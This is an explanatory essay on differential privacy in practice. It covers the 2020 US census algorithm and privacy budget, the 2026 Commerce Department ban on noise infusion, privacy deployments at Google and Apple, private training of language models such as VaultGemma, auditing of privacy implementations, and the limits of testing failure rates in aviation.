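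The noisy counts are right on average, but they don't fit together. A county's figure may differ from the sum of its tracts, and some counts are negative. The Bureau's tabulation software, however, accepts only a list of records, each representing one whole person. The second stage of the algorithm finds such a list, starting at the top:

1. For the whole country, it finds the non-negative counts that lie closest to the noisy ones, giving more weight to those with less noise.
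2. It rounds the results to whole numbers that still satisfy all the constraints, and fixes them.
3. It repeats both steps for the states, with the added condition that they sum to the national figures, and then continues down to the blocks.

Suppose a county's population has been fixed at 1,003 and the noisy counts for its two tracts are 612 and 395. The tract counts sum to 1,007, four too many. If both have the same amount of noise, the closest figures that sum to 1,003 are 610 and 393.

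This fitting is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, but it does introduce errors. If nobody in 1,000 blocks belongs to a certain ethnic group, and the noise added to each count has a standard deviation of 3, some of the noisy counts will be negative. The algorithm raises those to zero but leaves the positive ones alone, so each block gains about 1.2 people on average (σ/√(2π)), or about 1,200 in total. Because the total for the wider area is fixed, the algorithm has to subtract those people from places where the group does live, so small counts tend to come out too high and large ones too low.

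Abowd and colleagues describe controlling such errors as the hardest part of the implementation. They reduced the errors by fitting totals first and details afterwards. They also found that in an early version, a larger privacy budget sometimes made the results less accurate. With less noise, more of the fitted values came out as 0.999 instead of 1, so more of the results depended on a crude rounding step. They fixed this by making the rounding step account for broader totals as well as individual cells.

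The Bureau added no noise to some figures. It published exact populations for the states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, because the Constitution requires an "actual Enumeration" for dividing seats in the House of Representatives. It also kept the exact number of housing units in each block, and the number and type of occupied group quarters, such as prisons and nursing homes. Local governments see these counts when they help the Bureau update its address lists. The Bureau did add noise to the number of people living at the addresses.

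Publishing an exact figure is equivalent to allowing it unlimited privacy loss. The Bureau's accounting leaves out the figures that officials chose to publish exactly, so ρ = 2.63 covers only the privacy loss from the rest. A state total covers so many people that it reveals little on its own. But the mathematical guarantee no longer holds without qualification, and there is no standard way to include the exempt figures in ρ.

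After the redistricting files, the Bureau used the same 2020 data to produce the Demographic and Housing Characteristics File, which gave much more detail on age, families and housing. *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census Demographic and Housing Characteristics File* (Cumings-Menon, Ashmead and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Bureau made the new file agree with the redistricting files. This avoided publishing conflicting figures and let the new file reuse the accuracy of the earlier ones without further privacy loss. The additional detail still required additional privacy loss, so the total for the whole census was higher than 19.61, the ε announced for the redistricting files.

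### How the committee reached 19.61

The Bureau gave the decision to its Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, a group of senior officials. According to Abowd and colleagues, the committee's instructions generally asked for the smallest privacy loss that would meet a required level of accuracy. The committee did not start from a level of risk that respondents would accept.

The main accuracy target came from voting rights law, under which courts examine whether a district gives racial minorities a fair chance to elect their preferred candidates. For towns, reservations and similar areas with at least 500 people, the published share of the largest racial or ethnic group had to be within five percentage points of the enumerated share at least 95 per cent of the time. The Justice Department supplied examples of the smallest voting districts it examines. The Bureau's engineers then ran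 TopDown repeatedly on 2010 data to find the settings that met the target with the smallest privacy budget.

They published the results so that outsiders could compare them with the 2010 tables. Demonstration data from April 2021 had ε = 12.2. Among other faults, users found that counts for tribal areas were less accurate than in earlier tests and that errors differed between diverse and more uniform places. In June the Census Bureau (2021) announced a final ε of 19.61, with 17.14 for the file on persons and 2.47 for the file on housing. Most of the increase went to total population and to race by ethnicity, for block groups and larger areas.

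Some users wanted near-perfect counts for every block. The Bureau refused, because no working privacy system could provide them. It also published the program code and its settings, which it could never do with swapping. This let users see how the Bureau had divided the budget and argue about it, though the committee made the decision. Asking data users was a good way to learn which errors mattered to them, but respondents had no comparable way to show how much an extra unit of ε would harm them.

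### What a factor of 28 million means

At ε = 17.14, one person's data can change the odds of a suspicion by a factor of e^17.14, about 28 million. In the worst case, a one-in-a-million suspicion could rise to about 97 per cent. Raising the combined ε for the two files from 12.2 to 19.61 multiplied their worst-case factor by about 1,650.

Defenders of the system reply that this worst case will almost never happen. The Bureau converted from zCDP to ε at a δ of one in ten billion. Abowd and colleagues warn that a single pair of ε and δ gives a very incomplete picture. With Gaussian noise, ρ = 2.63 means the privacy loss follows a bell curve with a mean of at most 2.63 and a standard deviation of at most about 2.3. A loss of 17.14 would be more than six standard deviations above the mean. A typical loss changes the odds by a factor of e^2.63, about 14.

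A factor of 14 is far below 28 million, but it would still raise a suspicion of 10 per cent to about 61 per cent. An attacker deciding which of two equally likely records is the true one could be right about 87 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Even that attacker is unrealistically strong, because the calculation assumes that they already have every other record and that the two candidate records differ in a way that affects every group of counts. If an attacker knows a person's race, age and block group and wants to find out which block they live in, only the block-level counts help, and those used only part of the budget. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, by a group that included Bureau researchers, develops this sort of interpretation for the 2020 census. The 2023 reply to Ruggles and Van Riper also reports that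 the 2020 system defends against the reconstruction attack that worked on the 2010 tables. That is reassuring about a known attack, but the formal number is the only guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

Better accounting also lowers the total ε. The figure of 19.61 is the sum of two separately converted ε values. Adding the ρ values first and converting once gives about 18.2 by the simple formula, or about 16.7 by the exact formula for ordinary Gaussian noise. In *The 2020 United States Decennial Census Is More Private Than You (Might) Think* (2024), Buxin Su, Weijie Su and Chendi Wang tracked the privacy losses at each geographic level using the framework based on an attacker's false alarms and missed detections. They found that the Bureau could have made the data more accurate by reducing the variance of its noise by 15 to 25 per cent, while giving nearly the same privacy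 guarantee at each level.

### How accurate the counts were

In *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting* (2021), Christopher Kenny, Shiro Kuriwaki and four colleagues tested the April 2021 demonstration data. They found that TopDown tended to undercount racially or politically mixed precincts, and concluded that states could not reliably use such data to draw districts of equal population. Equal population is hardest to achieve for congressional districts, which many states equalise to within a single person.

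Aloni Cohen, Moon Duchin and two colleagues were more reassuring in *Census TopDown* (2021). Working with reconstructed data for Texas, they found that map-makers could still draw districts with tolerably equal populations and detect racially polarised voting. The two groups partly disagreed about how accurate the data needed to be. A difference of a few dozen people matters if the law treats the census as exact, but hardly matters if the census is treated as a count with errors of its own. The Bureau's follow-up survey estimated that the 2020 census had missed about 5 per cent of Hispanic residents and about 5 per cent of the population of Arkansas. Privacy noise did not cause the Arkansas undercount, because none was added to state totals.

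The final settings were better than those used for the April data. In 2021 Tommy Wright and Kyle Irimata, two Bureau statisticians, tested them on 2010 data. They looked at how many people an area needed for the share of its largest racial or ethnic group to stay within five percentage points of the published 2010 figure 95 per cent of the time. Block groups needed 450 to 499 people, and towns and similar places needed 200 to 249.

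Below those sizes, some of the results looked absurd. The 2020 census gave the village of Monowi, Nebraska, a population of two, although only one person lived there. It also put 14 people in a Chicago block that consists of a bend in the river. The Bureau advised users to combine blocks before relying on the figures, which is statistically sound but doesn't help a village trying to correct its population.

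*Evaluating bias and noise induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's privacy protection methods* (2024), by Kenny and several of the same colleagues, compared TopDown with the swapping used in earlier censuses and found the two similarly accurate. Errors from either method were generally no larger than other errors in the census, though they could be substantial in places with few people. *Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy* (2022), by Ryan Steed and colleagues, also found that ordinary data errors mattered more than privacy noise in the distribution of federal money for schools in poor districts. Ordinary errors misdirected about $1.06 billion in a year. Adding privacy noise at ε = 0.1, a far stricter setting than the Bureau's, would have misdirected about $50 million more.

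These comparisons support the 2020 system for most uses and most places. They also explain why it had so few supporters. Swapping had caused errors of a similar size for 30 years, but the Bureau had never published how large they were, so users had treated the tables as exact. Differential privacy allowed the Bureau to publish the amount of noise, and many users learned for the first time that census tables contained noise.

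Alabama sued in March 2021 to stop the Bureau from using the system, arguing that it would give the state deliberately altered figures for redistricting. In June, three federal judges refused to block it. Alabama later dropped the case, as Connecticut Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) recounts. States across the country drew their districts from the noisy data.

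### Order 216-26

On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department, to which the Bureau belongs, banned the method. Its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (Department Administrative Order 216-26), reads "Noise infusion shall not be used for any statistical product." The order covers the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates GDP. It makes coarsening, meaning rounding, wider categories or ranges, "the preferred category" of protection. The agencies may suppress figures only "as a last resort", when the law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usefulness.

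The stated reason for the ban is that the Department's "primary objective" is to give the public accurate and objective information. Under the order, any use of noise is inconsistent with the Department's policies. Title 13 remains in force, so the agencies still have to provide legally sufficient confidentiality, but with fewer tools.

The ban also covers much more than differential privacy. The order defines noise infusion as changing a dataset by adding random values to some of its entries, whether or not the noise comes with a privacy proof. The American Community Survey, which replaced the census's long questionnaire and runs every year, never used differential privacy, but the Bureau still had to rework the survey's protections. The Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which count jobs, hires and earnings by county and industry, have long relied on a random adjustment to each employer's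 figures. In a simulation without noise, the Bureau could publish only about 10 per cent of the indicators.

Supporters of the ban reasonably argue that how much accuracy to give up for privacy is a political choice that no theorem settles. Setting the privacy budget at 19.61 was already a policy decision, and an elected government can make a different one. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that the Bureau's acting director takes this position. The director says that the Bureau still interprets Title 13 as covering reconstruction, but that the acceptable level of risk is a matter of policy.

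The weakness of this argument is that the order sets no level of risk. A government that wanted more accurate tables could have raised ε, as the committee did in 2021. The order instead removes the method that put a number on the risk and prescribes others that don't. Suppose an agency rounds a published count to the nearest 10, and an attacker knows that 14 people in a village, not counting the target, have a certain illness. If the target doesn't have it, the agency publishes 10; if the target does, the total is 15 and the agency publishes 20. Either way, the attacker learns for certain whether the target has the illness. With 12 other known cases, the agency would publish 10 whether or not the target had it, so the attacker would learn nothing about the target from the count. The protection from rounding therefore depends on what the attacker knows, which agencies can't control.

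Suppression has a similar flaw. Abowd and colleagues point out that if an attacker learns the value of one hidden cell, perhaps from another agency's table, they can work out an arbitrarily large share of the others. *An American privacy emergency*, signed by Dwork and others, objects that grouping is open to the same attack as the brewery totals. An agency can stay safe by publishing far fewer totals, but users then lose information that adding noise would have preserved.

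*Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, by the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines, made the same objection within a week of the order, arguing that removing useful tools doesn't remove the underlying trade-off. *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), a briefing from APDU, an association of people who use public data, adds that noise often gives more accurate figures than rounding, and that even critics of the 2020 system worry about the ban. In Kansas, 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants, so even county tables could be difficult to publish. Schools that plan from the number of children at each age might get only counts for five-year or ten-year age bands.

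Users also objected to how the Department made the decision. The Bureau had spent years releasing test data and collecting complaints before it adopted TopDown, but the ban took effect immediately and without public comment, according to Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026). Georgetown CCF knew of no precedent for such an order.

### What has happened since

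By 10 June, the Bureau of Economic Analysis had dropped noise from a report on foreign investment. At a statistics conference at the start of August, Census Bureau officials conceded that they would have to stop publishing some data. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) bases its account on audience members' notes. One official acknowledged that small groups are the hardest to protect, but said they had also suffered most from earlier protections. The officials denied any political purpose, but experts and advocacy groups told the outlet they saw one, since conservative groups close to the administration had long campaigned against the 2020 method.

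Two days later the Census Bureau (2026) postponed the 2025 one-year results of the American Community Survey without setting a new date, while it looked for methods that complied with the order. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, wrote to the Commerce Secretary in September that the ban had directly caused the delay. In guidance for the state's data users, North Carolina's budget office reported that the ban had also disrupted planning for the 2030 census, and warned of less detailed local data (NC OSBM, 2026).

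The one-year results came out on 29 October, according to the Census Bureau's *Updates* (2026), about seven weeks later than the year before. The standard tables still covered places with at least 65,000 people, and simpler tables covered those with at least 20,000. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) identifies the one-year results as the survey's first under the new policy. The release shows that the Bureau can publish results from a major survey for large places without adding noise. The five-year results are a harder test because they cover areas as small as block groups and are the only source of local figures on most of the survey's subjects. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working toward publishing them in January 2027.

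For the 2030 census, the Bureau plans to release demonstration data in mid-2027 and ask for comments, according to *Census Bureau outlines how the new disclosure avoidance policy will affect its data products*, a post on a forum for data users. Users could then compare the loss of detail from coarsening with the errors from TopDown.

Before the ban, the Bureau had nearly everything that deploying differential privacy seems to require: a legal duty to protect people's confidentiality, sole control of the data, a limited set of tables, and a committee responsible for the privacy budget. The Commerce Secretary, who oversees the Bureau, could still withdraw the method without asking Congress to change the law, because Title 13 requires confidentiality but doesn't prescribe how to provide it.

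The ban applies to future publications and leaves the noisy 2020 files in place, though a lawsuit could change that. In 2025 America First Legal, a group co-founded by the White House adviser Stephen Miller, sued to force the Bureau to issue new 2020 results without differential privacy. Connecticut Public reported in June 2026 that three judges had ruled that the suit came too late and that the group had filed it again. If the Bureau had to publish exact versions of the same tables, the privacy loss would be unlimited, and the noise in the earlier files could no longer hide anything the exact tables revealed.

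## Differential privacy at Apple and Google, and how implementations are checked

The Census Bureau released its privacy budget and its program code, so outsiders could argue about both. A technology company that collects data from its own customers chooses ε by itself and can change it in a software update. Google and Apple's first large-scale uses of differential privacy followed the local model, in which each device adds noise to its data before sending anything.

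### Stored answers in Google's Chrome browser

Google wanted to know how often malicious software changes settings in Chrome, such as the default search engine, without collecting each user's settings. Randomized response, the survey method with two coin flips, gives ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, for a single answer. But Google wanted to update its statistics continually, and the protection weakens when the same person answers repeatedly. Each Yes triples the odds that the true answer is Yes, and each No divides them by three. If a browser flips new coins for each of 100 daily reports and answers Yes 75 times, someone who started with even odds ends up with odds of 3^50, or about 7 × 10^23, to one.

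Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova (2014), in *RAPPOR*, solved this problem by having the browser randomise each answer twice. For a yes-or-no setting, it works like this:

1. The browser randomises the true answer once with the two coins and stores the result for good. The stored answer matches the true one 75 per cent of the time.
2. For every report, the browser randomises the stored answer again. With the settings that Erlingsson and colleagues used in their trials, a stored Yes produces a reported Yes 75 per cent of the time and a stored No produces one 50 per cent of the time.

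A browser whose true answer is Yes therefore reports Yes with probability 68.75 per cent, and one whose true answer is No does so with probability 56.25 per cent. A single report changes the odds by a factor of at most 1.4, which makes ε about 0.34. Someone who collects a browser's reports for years can work out the stored answer but nothing more, so the total ε never exceeds ln 3. The second step is needed because a browser's stored answers to many questions would together form a unique pattern, which a website or an insider could use to track the browser.

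Google can still estimate the total. If every true answer were No, about 562,500 of a million browsers would be expected to report Yes, and each true Yes adds 0.125 to that expected count. If 575,000 report Yes, the extra 12,500 implies that about 100,000 browsers have the changed setting. The coin flips give this estimate a standard deviation of about 4,000.

The limit of ln 3 holds only while the true answer stays the same. Erlingsson and colleagues give the extreme example of a device that reports its owner's age in days. The true answer changes predictably every day, so the stored answers together reveal the owner's age.

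They also extended the method to text by turning each word or name into a pattern of bits and randomising every bit. In one trial they collected 186,792 reports of running programs from 10,133 Windows computers. They identified ten programs, one of which was malicious and accounted for an estimated 2.6 per cent of reports. The ε for each report was 1.07, but the average computer sent about 18 reports, so by basic composition its total ε was nearly 20.

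Finding rare values takes a lot of data. At ε = ln 3, detecting a value shared by 1 per cent of users takes a million reports, and detecting one shared by 0.01 per cent takes ten billion.

### Apple's renewable budget

Apple announced in June 2016 that it would use local differential privacy, but it did not disclose ε. In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017), Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked out ε from the software. They decompiled the code, typed emoji and invented words into the Notes app, watched what the system stored and sent, and altered its configuration files to see what changed.

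Each item that left the computer had an ε of 1 or 2, which is in the range researchers usually recommend. But Apple allowed several items a day:

| Type of data | ε per item | Items allowed per day | ε per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

An ε of 16 allows the odds to change by a factor of nearly nine million. The links feature did not yet work on Macs, so the actual limit was an ε of 6 a day there and 14 on iPhones. The allowance renewed every day and any unused part carried over, so someone who typed no emoji for 20 days could then send 20 of them within two days. At 6 a day, the total permitted over a year is 2,190. A privacy filter stops answering when the budget runs out, but Apple's system resumed the next day.

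These totals are upper limits, and they assume that someone can link reports from the same device. Apple said that it attached no identifiers to the reports and periodically deleted the reports from its servers. If so, an attacker who stole them would learn much less than the totals suggest. But users then have to trust Apple's handling of the data, which the local model is meant to make unnecessary.

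Tang and colleagues praised the deployment and found safeguards in it, including a maximum ε of 2 per item written into the code. They objected mainly to the secrecy. Between two minor versions of macOS, Apple doubled the number of new words it could collect each day. A test version of the next iPhone software raised the permitted daily privacy loss by at least 29. Users had agreed to the collection by ticking a box that gave no numbers, so they could not have noticed either change.

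### Training a neural network privately

Language models can memorise passages of their training text and repeat them word for word, including people's personal details. Martín Abadi and six co-authors published the standard way to prevent this in 2016. It is called DP-SGD, and it changes how the model learns at each step:

1. Pick a random batch of training examples, giving each example the same small chance of selection.
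2. For each example separately, calculate the gradient, which is the list of small changes to the model's parameters that would most reduce its error on that example.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length is greater than a fixed limit, shrink it to the limit. With a limit of 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise to every entry and divide by the batch size.
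5. Change the model by that noisy average, and add the step's privacy loss to the running account.

Clipping limits how much any one example can change the model, just as a cap on incomes limits how much one person can change a published sum. Without it, one unusual example could change the model by an arbitrarily large amount, so no amount of noise would be enough. Clipping also accounts for much of DP-SGD's extra computation, because it needs a separate gradient for each example, while ordinary training needs only the average. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) tested DP-SGD on a model with only one billion parameters because larger ones required too much computation.

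Google's VaultGemma also has one billion parameters. When it was released in 2025, it was the largest language model with publicly available weights that had been trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports 100,000 training steps, each using about 518,000 text sequences, with each sequence 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words) long. The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.61 times the clipping limit. If every sequence had taken part in every step, the total privacy loss would have been about ρ = 132,000 in the units of zCDP, which is effectively no protection.

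The guarantee depends on selecting sequences at random. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or nearly 13 billion sequences, so each sequence had about a 1 in 24,500 chance of joining any given batch and was used in only about four steps on average. An attacker doesn't know which steps those were. With this taken into account, Sinha and colleagues calculated a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10. That δ is about one divided by the number of sequences, and practitioners usually want it to be smaller.

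Noise does less damage when it is spread over more examples, which is why the batches were so large. Processing them took 2,048 of Google's specialised chips. Even so, the model is much weaker than Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size. It is closer to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019:

| Test (per cent correct) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
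| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Privacy doesn't account for the whole gap with Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the data and methods of the previous generation, Gemma 2. But the largest relative drop is on trivia, as one would expect, since private training keeps a model from learning facts that appear in only a few sequences. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the share of true statements in each model's answers. On science topics the average was 39.5 per cent for VaultGemma and 50.4 per cent for Gemma 3.

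Developers can use less computation by starting with an ordinary model and applying DP-SGD only during fine-tuning, the shorter second stage of training on specialised data. A hospital could protect its patients' notes this way. But Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model "private" is misleading, because it may already have memorised personal details from the web pages used in the first stage.

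### Protecting a sequence or protecting a person

The unit of protection is the data that one dataset contains and its neighbour lacks. In the noisy count examples, it was one person. For VaultGemma it is one sequence of 1,024 tokens, so the guarantee is relative to a model trained without that sequence.

Someone whose home address appears on 50 web pages may be in 50 sequences. By the rule for groups, the factor on the odds is at most e^(50 × 2), or e^100, which is no limit in practice. The same problem can arise with a single document, because Google sampled some documents up to seven times and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. For seven copies of the same sequence, the limit on the factor rises from about 7 to e^(7 × 2), or about 1.2 million.

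Sinha and colleagues also tested directly for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checking whether it continued with the next 50. Every earlier Gemma model reproduced some passages, but VaultGemma reproduced none, even when up to a tenth of the continuation could differ. This is good evidence against word-for-word copying, but the test didn't check whether the model could state a person's address in other words after reading it on many pages.

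To protect each person as a whole, Google would need to know which of the 13 billion sequences concern the same person, but web text isn't labelled by person. A company with user accounts can group its data by person much more easily.

Differences in the unit make published values of ε very hard to compare:

| Deployment | ε | What the ε covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 census, redistricting file on persons | 17.14 | Everything in one person's record |
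| RAPPOR trial on Windows programs | 1.07 | One report from one computer |
| Apple, 2017 | 1 or 2 | One typed word, emoji or similar item |
| VaultGemma | 2 | One sequence of about 750 words |

The census has by far the largest ε, but it is the only one of the four whose ε covers a person's entire contribution to the dataset.

### When the code breaks the proof

A proof of differential privacy applies to a mathematical procedure, but a computer only approximates that procedure. In 2012 Ilya Mironov showed that this difference could destroy the guarantee. The Laplace distribution covers all real numbers, but computers store numbers to about 16 significant digits, and the usual method of drawing Laplace noise can't produce every number the computer can store.

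Suppose a program can add noise of 1.37 or 1.41 but nothing in between (the real gaps are much smaller). If the true count is 412, it can publish 413.37 but not 413.39. If the true count is 411, it might publish 413.39 by adding noise of 2.39. Anyone who sees 413.39 then knows that the count isn't 412, so the privacy loss is unlimited, however small the documented ε. Mironov found this flaw in all four general-purpose differential privacy systems then available to the public.

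Whole-number noise avoids the gaps if the program draws it with exact arithmetic. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) presents SampCert, a set of programs that draw whole-number Laplace and Gaussian noise this way. Its developers proved the programs correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Organisations can extract the verified code and use it directly. The proof doesn't yet cover timing. If a program takes longer to draw a large noise value than a small one, someone who times it could learn about the noise.

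Most of a real system lies outside the noise generator, and errors there can be just as serious. For instance, a programmer might clip the average gradient instead of each example's gradient. The program would still run and produce a good model, probably better than a correct program would, so nobody would have a reason to complain.

In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues tested a new training method that came with a proof, public code and reported results 30 times better than the previous best. They showed with 99.9999999 per cent confidence that the code did not meet its claimed guarantee. They describe errors in both proofs and programs as surprisingly common.

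### Auditing by guessing

Tramèr and colleagues did this by treating the definition as a prediction about how well somebody can guess. An auditor chooses one distinctive training example and trains the model many times, half of them with the example and half without. A guesser looks at each finished model and says whether the example was in its training data. If the program is differentially private, the rate of correct "in" guesses can be at most e^ε times the rate of false ones, plus δ. Turning this around gives a lower bound:

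ε ≥ ln((rate of correct "in" guesses − δ) / rate of false "in" guesses)

Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models with the example and 1,000 without it, and the guesser answers "in" for 600 of the first group and 60 of the second. The ratio is 10, so the best estimate is that ε is at least ln 10, or about 2.3. To allow for luck, the auditor calculates with 95 per cent confidence that the true rates are at least 56.9 per cent for the first group and at most 7.7 per cent for the second, which lowers the bound to about 2.0. The auditor can therefore conclude, without finding the bug, that a developer who claimed ε = 1 made a mistake.

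An audit can refute a privacy claim but can't confirm one. If the guesser does no better than chance, the program may be private, or the guesser may be bad at guessing. The number of runs also limits what an audit can detect. Even a guesser who guessed right on all 2,000 models would prove only that ε is at least about 5.6, so this audit could not refute a claim of ε = 6.

Known attacks often do much worse than the formal limit allows. In tests on fine-tuning, *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* found that attacks were little better than random guessing at ε = 10, where the definition allows one training example to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 22,000. The formal limit may overstate the risk to ordinary training examples, or there may be better attacks that are still undiscovered. Audits alone can't distinguish between these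 explanations.

Training a large model 2,000 times is infeasible. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) describes a method that needs only one run. The auditor creates many distinctive examples, flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data, and then guesses whether each one was included. This takes far less compute, but *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) reports that for some algorithms the resulting bound seems to stay below the true ε, however many examples the auditor uses.

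Both methods examine only a program's inputs and outputs. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) argues that this works poorly for modern systems, which chain many different components together. It proposes that developers use a "privacy debugger" that has some access to the software's inner workings while they write it. An outside auditor would need the company's cooperation to use such a tool.

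### What a buyer can ask

Few customers can decompile an operating system or audit a model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote its differential privacy guidelines for organisations that have to judge other people's claims. It gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone, which differential privacy cannot guarantee at any useful ε.

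The final version, by Near, Darais and Lefkovitz (2025), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, arranges the parts of a guarantee as a pyramid, with ε at the top. Near and Darais's draft of the guidelines (2023) explains that each layer depends on the ones below it, so a buyer has to examine them all. In practice that comes down to questions such as these:

- What are ε and δ? The draft regards an ε of 1 or less as strong protection in most cases. For values up to 20, which many deployments use, it says the protection depends heavily on the situation.
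- What is the unit of protection? Two guarantees with the same ε aren't comparable if one covers a person and the other a single purchase.
- Who wrote the code, and has anyone tested it? The draft compares differential privacy to cryptography, which is easy to get wrong, and recommends existing libraries over new code.
- Who can see the raw data, and how does the company store it?

The draft describes itself as a first step toward standards and certification. Certification would help most with customers who can't evaluate the answers themselves. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, but the Department's ban on noise doesn't apply to NIST.

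A buyer also needs to know what other organisations have chosen. In 2019 Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan proposed a public register of these choices in a paper subtitled *Expose Your Epsilons!* For years the closest thing to such a register was an informal web page, Desfontaines's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, whose main list includes only projects that publish both their parameters and their unit.

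A register of differential privacy deployments opened in September 2025 under OpenDP, an open-source project based at Harvard. Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025) describe its prototype in *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry*. They filled it with 21 deployments, giving the parameters, the unit, who adds the noise and the reasons for these choices, and then watched 16 practitioners use it. The practitioners rated deployments more highly when the entries gave more detail, which gives companies some reason to be open. But they also worried that an entry could attract regulators, and that others might copy a popular but poor choice of ε until it became the norm.

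*A Community‐Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Howarth, Altman and colleagues, 2025) proposed that NIST host the register. In March 2026, OpenDP's *References and resources* reported that the group was still revising the proposal. Howarth, a NIST scientist, presented a timeline that put the launch of the NIST version at about August 2026. Taking part is voluntary, so a company can still keep its ε undisclosed, as Apple did in 2016.

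## Failure-rate targets in aviation and self-driving cars: what testing can establish

Long before anyone audited privacy software, engineers knew that safety claims are hard to confirm by testing. They traditionally certify safety as a maximum failure rate, and confirming a very low rate takes an enormous number of trials. The best-known example is civil aviation's limit of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

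Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, apply this target to a whole fleet. If 1,000 aircraft each fly about 3,300 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet flies about 100 million hours. A system that only just meets the target has about a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe in that time. Each aircraft has many such systems, so the target is less extreme than it sounds.

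### The 3/n rule

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing in every trial, and no trial affects another. The probability of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

If a system fails each trial independently with probability p, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. When p is 3/n, that chance is about e^(−3), or 5 per cent, and it is lower still when p is higher. An engineer who sees n trials without a failure can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Certifying at that confidence that at most one agent episode in 1,000 leaks a customer's data would need about 3,000 test episodes without a leak.

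The aviation target would need three billion clean hours. A hundred aircraft flying day and night would take about 3,400 years to complete them.

### Calculating the rate from components

Engineers avoid this problem by testing the parts and calculating the failure rate for the whole. Suppose three computers control an aircraft's flaps and vote on every command, so that the system fails only if at least two fail in the same hour. Each computer has a one in 100,000 chance of failing in any hour. Engineers can confirm that rate with 300,000 hours of testing, which 100 computers can complete in about four months. If the failures are independent, the chance that a given pair fails in the same hour is one in ten billion. There are three pairs, so the system's failure rate is about three in ten billion per hour, which is within the target.

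The calculation holds only if the failures are independent. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli do not accept this assumption for software, but they do for hardware that wears out or breaks, provided that the computers sit in separate, well-shielded boxes with their own power supplies.

### Why the calculation fails for software

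Software faults are present from the start rather than caused by wear, so three computers running the same program will all make the same mistake when they receive the same input. Some engineers hoped to avoid this by having separate teams write different programs to the same specification. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07 per cent of inputs, but they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain this partly by the fact that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that causes one team's program to fail is more likely to cause another's to fail.

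A long test without joint failures doesn't prove that programs fail independently either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would calculate a failure rate about 300 times too low. To rule out such an error, they would have to measure joint failures directly, which again takes billions of hours.

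Debugging brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and those left cause failures only rarely. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from testing a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Each repair can also introduce a new fault.

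They also ask what someone with no prior opinion of a program should believe after watching it run for t₀ hours without a failure. With a standard way of representing such ignorance, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and about a one-in-a-million chance of running a billion. Any greater confidence must rest on reasons other than the test. The developer's record is one possible reason, but it adds less than one might expect. If a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, a similar calculation gives a probability of 11/12, or about 92 per cent, that the next one will succeed.

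Software can still be extremely reliable. Telephone switches in the US reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers learned how reliable the switches were by running many copies for years, whereas an aircraft must be certified before it carries passengers.

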